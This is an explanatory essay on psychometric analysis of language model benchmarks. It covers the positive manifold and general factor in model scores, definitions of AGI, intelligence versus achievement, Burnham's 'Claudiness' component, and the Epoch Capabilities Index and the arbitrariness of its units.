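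Burnell and colleagues found one clear difference between the factors. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). This makes sense because such training moves a model away from plain next-word prediction. Ilić and Gignac were unlikely to detect this difference because they took most of their tests from MMLU.

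More recent benchmarks cover a wider range of practical tasks, and scores on them still correlate strongly. The research organisation Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was only slightly higher for benchmarks in the same category (0.79) than for those in different categories (0.68). Some pairs had only five models in common, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years give higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

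*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) factor-analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, including science questions, programming, competition mathematics and tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every loading was above 0.76. Among results from newer models and tests, this is the closest match to the 2024 result. The 75% is a factor percentage, so it can be compared directly with Ilić and Gignac's 66%. However, the analysis did not control for model size, date or ancestry, any of which could have raised the figure.

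The same researchers also gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the test-taker looks for tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes known to be empty. In another, they sort cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning. The third was Raven's matrices, the kind of figural puzzle that Ilić and Gignac's study lacked. A model's average over the three tests correlated 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks, so the general factor seems to extend to some tasks very unlike those benchmarks.

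The image version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so a substantial positive correlation is still possible. Three of the models also scored at about the level of guessing (12.5%), which leaves little real variation to correlate with other scores.

The other scores are harder to dismiss. Qwen3-VL, an openly available model from Alibaba, solved 49% of the puzzles and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 28%, while people average 81%. The models did much better when Haznitrama and colleagues replaced the images with text, so some of the difficulty may lie in seeing the shapes rather than reasoning about them. On the text puzzles, the best models equalled or outscored a small group of human volunteers.

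## What the factor says about artificial general intelligence

### Two meanings of AGI

Most researchers who write about artificial general intelligence (AGI) use the term to mean a level of performance, usually a human's. Shortly before the 2024 study, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) proposed another meaning in *Defining intelligence*. They describe AGI as the variance that AI systems' scores share across a wide range of tasks, both verbal and spatial. The evidence for it would be a positive manifold. They point out that general intelligence in psychology has never meant a high level of ability. The general factor appears among people at every level, and researchers have also found one in dogs, deer and orangutans.

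Models can perform much worse on every test without any change in the general factor. The models Ilić and Gignac tested averaged 49% across the 12 tests. If every model had scored 20 points lower on every test, the average would have been 29%, but each model would have been as far above or below the average as before. (Some scores would have fallen below zero, but that doesn't affect the calculation.) Every correlation would therefore have stayed the same, as would every loading and the 66% of variance that the factor explains.

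Gignac and Szodorai's definition is awkward to apply if every model answers every question correctly. The scores would not vary, so there would be no correlations to calculate, and a factor analysis would give no evidence of AGI. A positive manifold is also a property of a group of systems, so nobody can observe one in a single model, although each model in a larger sample gets a factor score that ranks it against the others.

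In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use the more common meaning of AGI, an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the proficiency of its cognitive skills. They also start from CHC theory, but they use it as a checklist of ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points. A total of 100 would count as AGI. They assessed two OpenAI models on tasks modelled on human tests.

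| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, the kind of pattern that produces a positive manifold. But both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. A factor analysis of models that all lack this ability would miss what Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

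### Intelligence or achievement

The title of the 2024 paper ends with the question of whether its results indicate "artificial general intelligence or achievement". The distinction comes from Gignac and Szodorai, who define intelligence as the maximum capacity to achieve a new goal, whether through perception and thought, as in people, or through computation. An intelligence test needs standardised tasks that have objectively correct answers and are new to whoever takes it. Ideally, people taking the test don't know what kind of question to expect. Achievement is what someone has learned to do in a particular field through teaching or practice. A bar examination measures achievement because the candidates have studied for it.

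Novelty matters because practice can raise a score without raising the ability behind it. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two students in one experiment reached 68 and 82 digits after about 250 hours of practice. In a later study, however, training on digits did not help people remember letters. People who retake Raven's matrices also improve, and the studies that Gignac and Szodorai review attribute this to better test-taking strategies and familiarity with the format, not better reasoning.

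AI systems often train on material similar or identical to the tests. Test questions can also get into the training text by accident, even when developers try to keep them out. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in early 2024 that AI systems had shown achievement, and perhaps expertise, but that the evidence for intelligence was questionable. That conclusion was about the systems of the time and does not settle the matter for later ones.

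The psychologist Douglas Detterman had raised a similar objection in 2011, after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. IBM had built Watson for that quiz, and Detterman expected it to do badly on reasoning tasks. He proposed that experts on human intelligence write a new set of IQ tests for computers, with two levels of challenge. At the first level, programmers could supply data and algorithms afterwards, much as IBM had prepared Watson for the quiz. At the second, the computer would have to organise information itself, using only the algorithms it already had. In his view, only success at the second level would show true intelligence.

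Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may have met the second challenge to some extent, since developers know that they should not train on benchmark questions. This is generous, because experts on human intelligence did not write the tests, and the MMLU questions had been public since 2020, so many models' training text could have included them. Ilić and Gignac add that models often fail to apply their skills in new settings and make mistakes that people of modest ability avoid.

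They therefore chose the neutral word "ability" for their factor. They would also want spatial tests before calling it general intelligence, but they had none, and their tests of fluid reasoning were weak. A narrow set of tests tends to inflate a general factor. They respond that even the verbal tests in the Wechsler scales, a standard set of human intelligence tests, correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the language model tests.

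But much of that gap may be due to measurement error, which lowers correlations. The language model tests are very long and had a median reliability of 0.97, where 1 means no random error. For the Wechsler tests, Ilić and Gignac cite a reliability of 0.88 from the manual, but say it is probably 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Dividing a correlation by the reliability of the tests gives a rough estimate of what it would be without error. This is 0.73/0.97 = 0.75 for the language models, and for the human verbal tests it is about 0.65 with the manual's figure and 0.74 with the lower ones. The general factor in language models may therefore be little stronger than the one in human verbal tests.

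Correlations alone can't separate intelligence from achievement. Most of Spearman's measures were school examination results, which are achievement scores, and they formed a positive manifold. Models that had memorised different shares of the answers would also produce one. If one model knew 80% of the answers to every test and another knew 40%, the first would score higher on all of them, and the correlations between tests would be close to 1.

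Newly written questions would be better evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing test questions or using similar but distinct ones. If memorised answers explained the general factor, models that had seen the original questions should show the largest drop in scores on the new ones, and the correlations should change. Unsolved research problems rule out memorised answers because no training text can contain the solutions.

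Ilić and Gignac tentatively suggest that language models share an underlying efficiency in processing information, much as some psychologists attribute g to mental speed. Their study did not measure efficiency. Gignac and Szodorai propose testing such theories by varying the processing speed and efficiency of AI systems, which psychologists can't do with people, and observing whether the correlations between abilities change.

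### One ability or many separate efforts

Even if models can solve new problems, the general factor need not be a single ability. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two possible causes of the correlations. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, there are many independent abilities, and developers have to work on each separately, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

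A simple example shows how the contingent world could produce a general factor. Suppose that a model's score on a coding test is the developer's budget plus some random noise, and its score on a law test is the same budget plus separate noise. The budget and the two noise terms are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Only the budget is common to both scores, so their covariance is 1. Each score has a variance of 2, so the correlation is

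1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5

Twelve tests of this kind would produce a general factor about as strong as g in people. For a correlation of 0.73, the variance of the budget would need to be 2.7 times that of the noise. But teaching one of these models law would not improve its coding. As with Thomson's dice, the statistics fit a general factor even though no general ability produced the scores.

In the 2024 sample, model size doesn't fully explain the correlation between tests, because a substantial correlation remains when size is held constant. The quality of the training data or the effort put into fine-tuning could also contribute.

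Burnham ran a PCA on Epoch AI's benchmark data. The first component's weights were all positive, and it captured about half of the variance, which is within the range that Krakauer gives for human tests. However, many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Burnham filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar cases. This probably makes the data look more orderly than they are.

The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer or acts over many steps, and negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's saw at once that it picked out Anthropic's Claude models, and Burnham called it "Claudiness". The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

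Burnham reads this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and other practical tasks and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Burnham acknowledges that the evidence is weak, and the borderline component is not the only reason. Human abilities have group factors as well as a general one, so a deep ability can coexist with some specialisation. The negative weights don't show a trade-off either. As in Krakauer's analysis, when the first component has only positive weights, later ones must have some negative weights. A model with a high score on Claudiness is worse at mathematics than its overall performance would suggest, but it may still be better at it than most other models.

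Burnham thinks the heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. If training in one field reliably improved performance in all the others, developers would have less reason to buy data for each industry. But they might buy it even if skills transferred well.

A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. In the deep world, scores on it should correlate with general capability. But outsiders don't know what the training data contains, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. The psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues gave to ten models come closer to this, but these tests are well known, and descriptions of them may have been in the training data. Developers could also test transfer directly by training a model on one skill and measuring the effect on others.

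Whether the general factor is contingent matters for forecasts. If it is, models can still improve at almost everything, but only while developers can pay for each improvement.

### One score for each model

Ilić and Gignac also conclude that a reliable general factor justifies giving each model one overall score. This holds whether the factor comes from a deep ability or from developers' budgets, because a total score on their 12 tests would rank the models well in either case.

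Gignac and Ilić then tried to get such scores from fewer questions. In *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025), they used the results of 591 models to select about 60 questions from each of three benchmarks, including HellaSwag, a common-sense test with 10,042 questions. The short versions had reliabilities of 0.96 to 0.99 and correlated at about 0.90 with the full ones. With so little random error, one would expect correlations of 0.97 or more, so the selected questions probably measure something slightly different or have a different spread of difficulty. Short tests could also help with the questions about AGI, because people can take them too, which would allow direct comparisons with models, and because test makers could more easily write new versions that no model has seen.

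The Epoch Capabilities Index goes further and combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0 and 100%. When α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A model one unit below the difficulty should score 27%, and one two units above it should score 88%.

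Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is under a fifth of the possible combinations, but the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It likens the index to an IQ test, but an index of 150 does not correspond to a human IQ of 150.

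Psychologists value g largely because it predicts success outside the tests, such as at school and work. Gignac and Szodorai want similar evidence for AI. Ho and colleagues offer some, using data from the research organisation METR on the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The index accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of this length, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. But METR's tasks are themselves a benchmark, so this result doesn't show that the index predicts how useful a model is at work.

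AI developers have adopted the method too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview mentions an internal version of the index, separate from the public one. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic combined its own benchmarks with external ones and used this version to track capability growth in the evaluations its safety policy requires.

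But a single number can hide differences among a model's abilities. The equation assumes that capability has one dimension without testing this, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is not literally true. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low index despite being very capable in their field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

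The problem is more serious when a task needs several abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90 points out of 100 but none for long-term memory storage. Its total would look close to human level, yet it would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. The profile is still needed when the general factor is strong, because all the models may share the same weakness.

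### The size of a point

A second objection concerns the index's units. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Claims about the speed of progress rely on this linearity. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. It also estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

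The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the equal units come from the choice of curve, not the data. Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. One could replace each number C with e^C, which gives 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and adjust the curve to match. The new equation would predict the same benchmark scores, so no score could show which scale was right. Yet the steps between models are equal on the first scale, while on the second the later step is nearly three times as large as the earlier one. IQ has the same problem, because test makers fit the scores to a bell curve by convention.

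According to the essay, another plausible curve would leave the broad picture much the same, and the bigger problem is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Many of those released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. They also separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. The index could therefore have shifted towards what the new models do best, which could explain some of the acceleration.

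The essay calls its evidence for this far from conclusive. METR's data also show an acceleration in 2024, though a smaller one of 40%, and the essay suggests that METR's tasks may have changed in a similar way. A simulation in the paper behind the index is also a reason for caution. Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, and it reported one 38% of the time on average. Rankings are much less sensitive to the choice of curve, so the index is better evidence of which model is more capable than of how much more capable it is.
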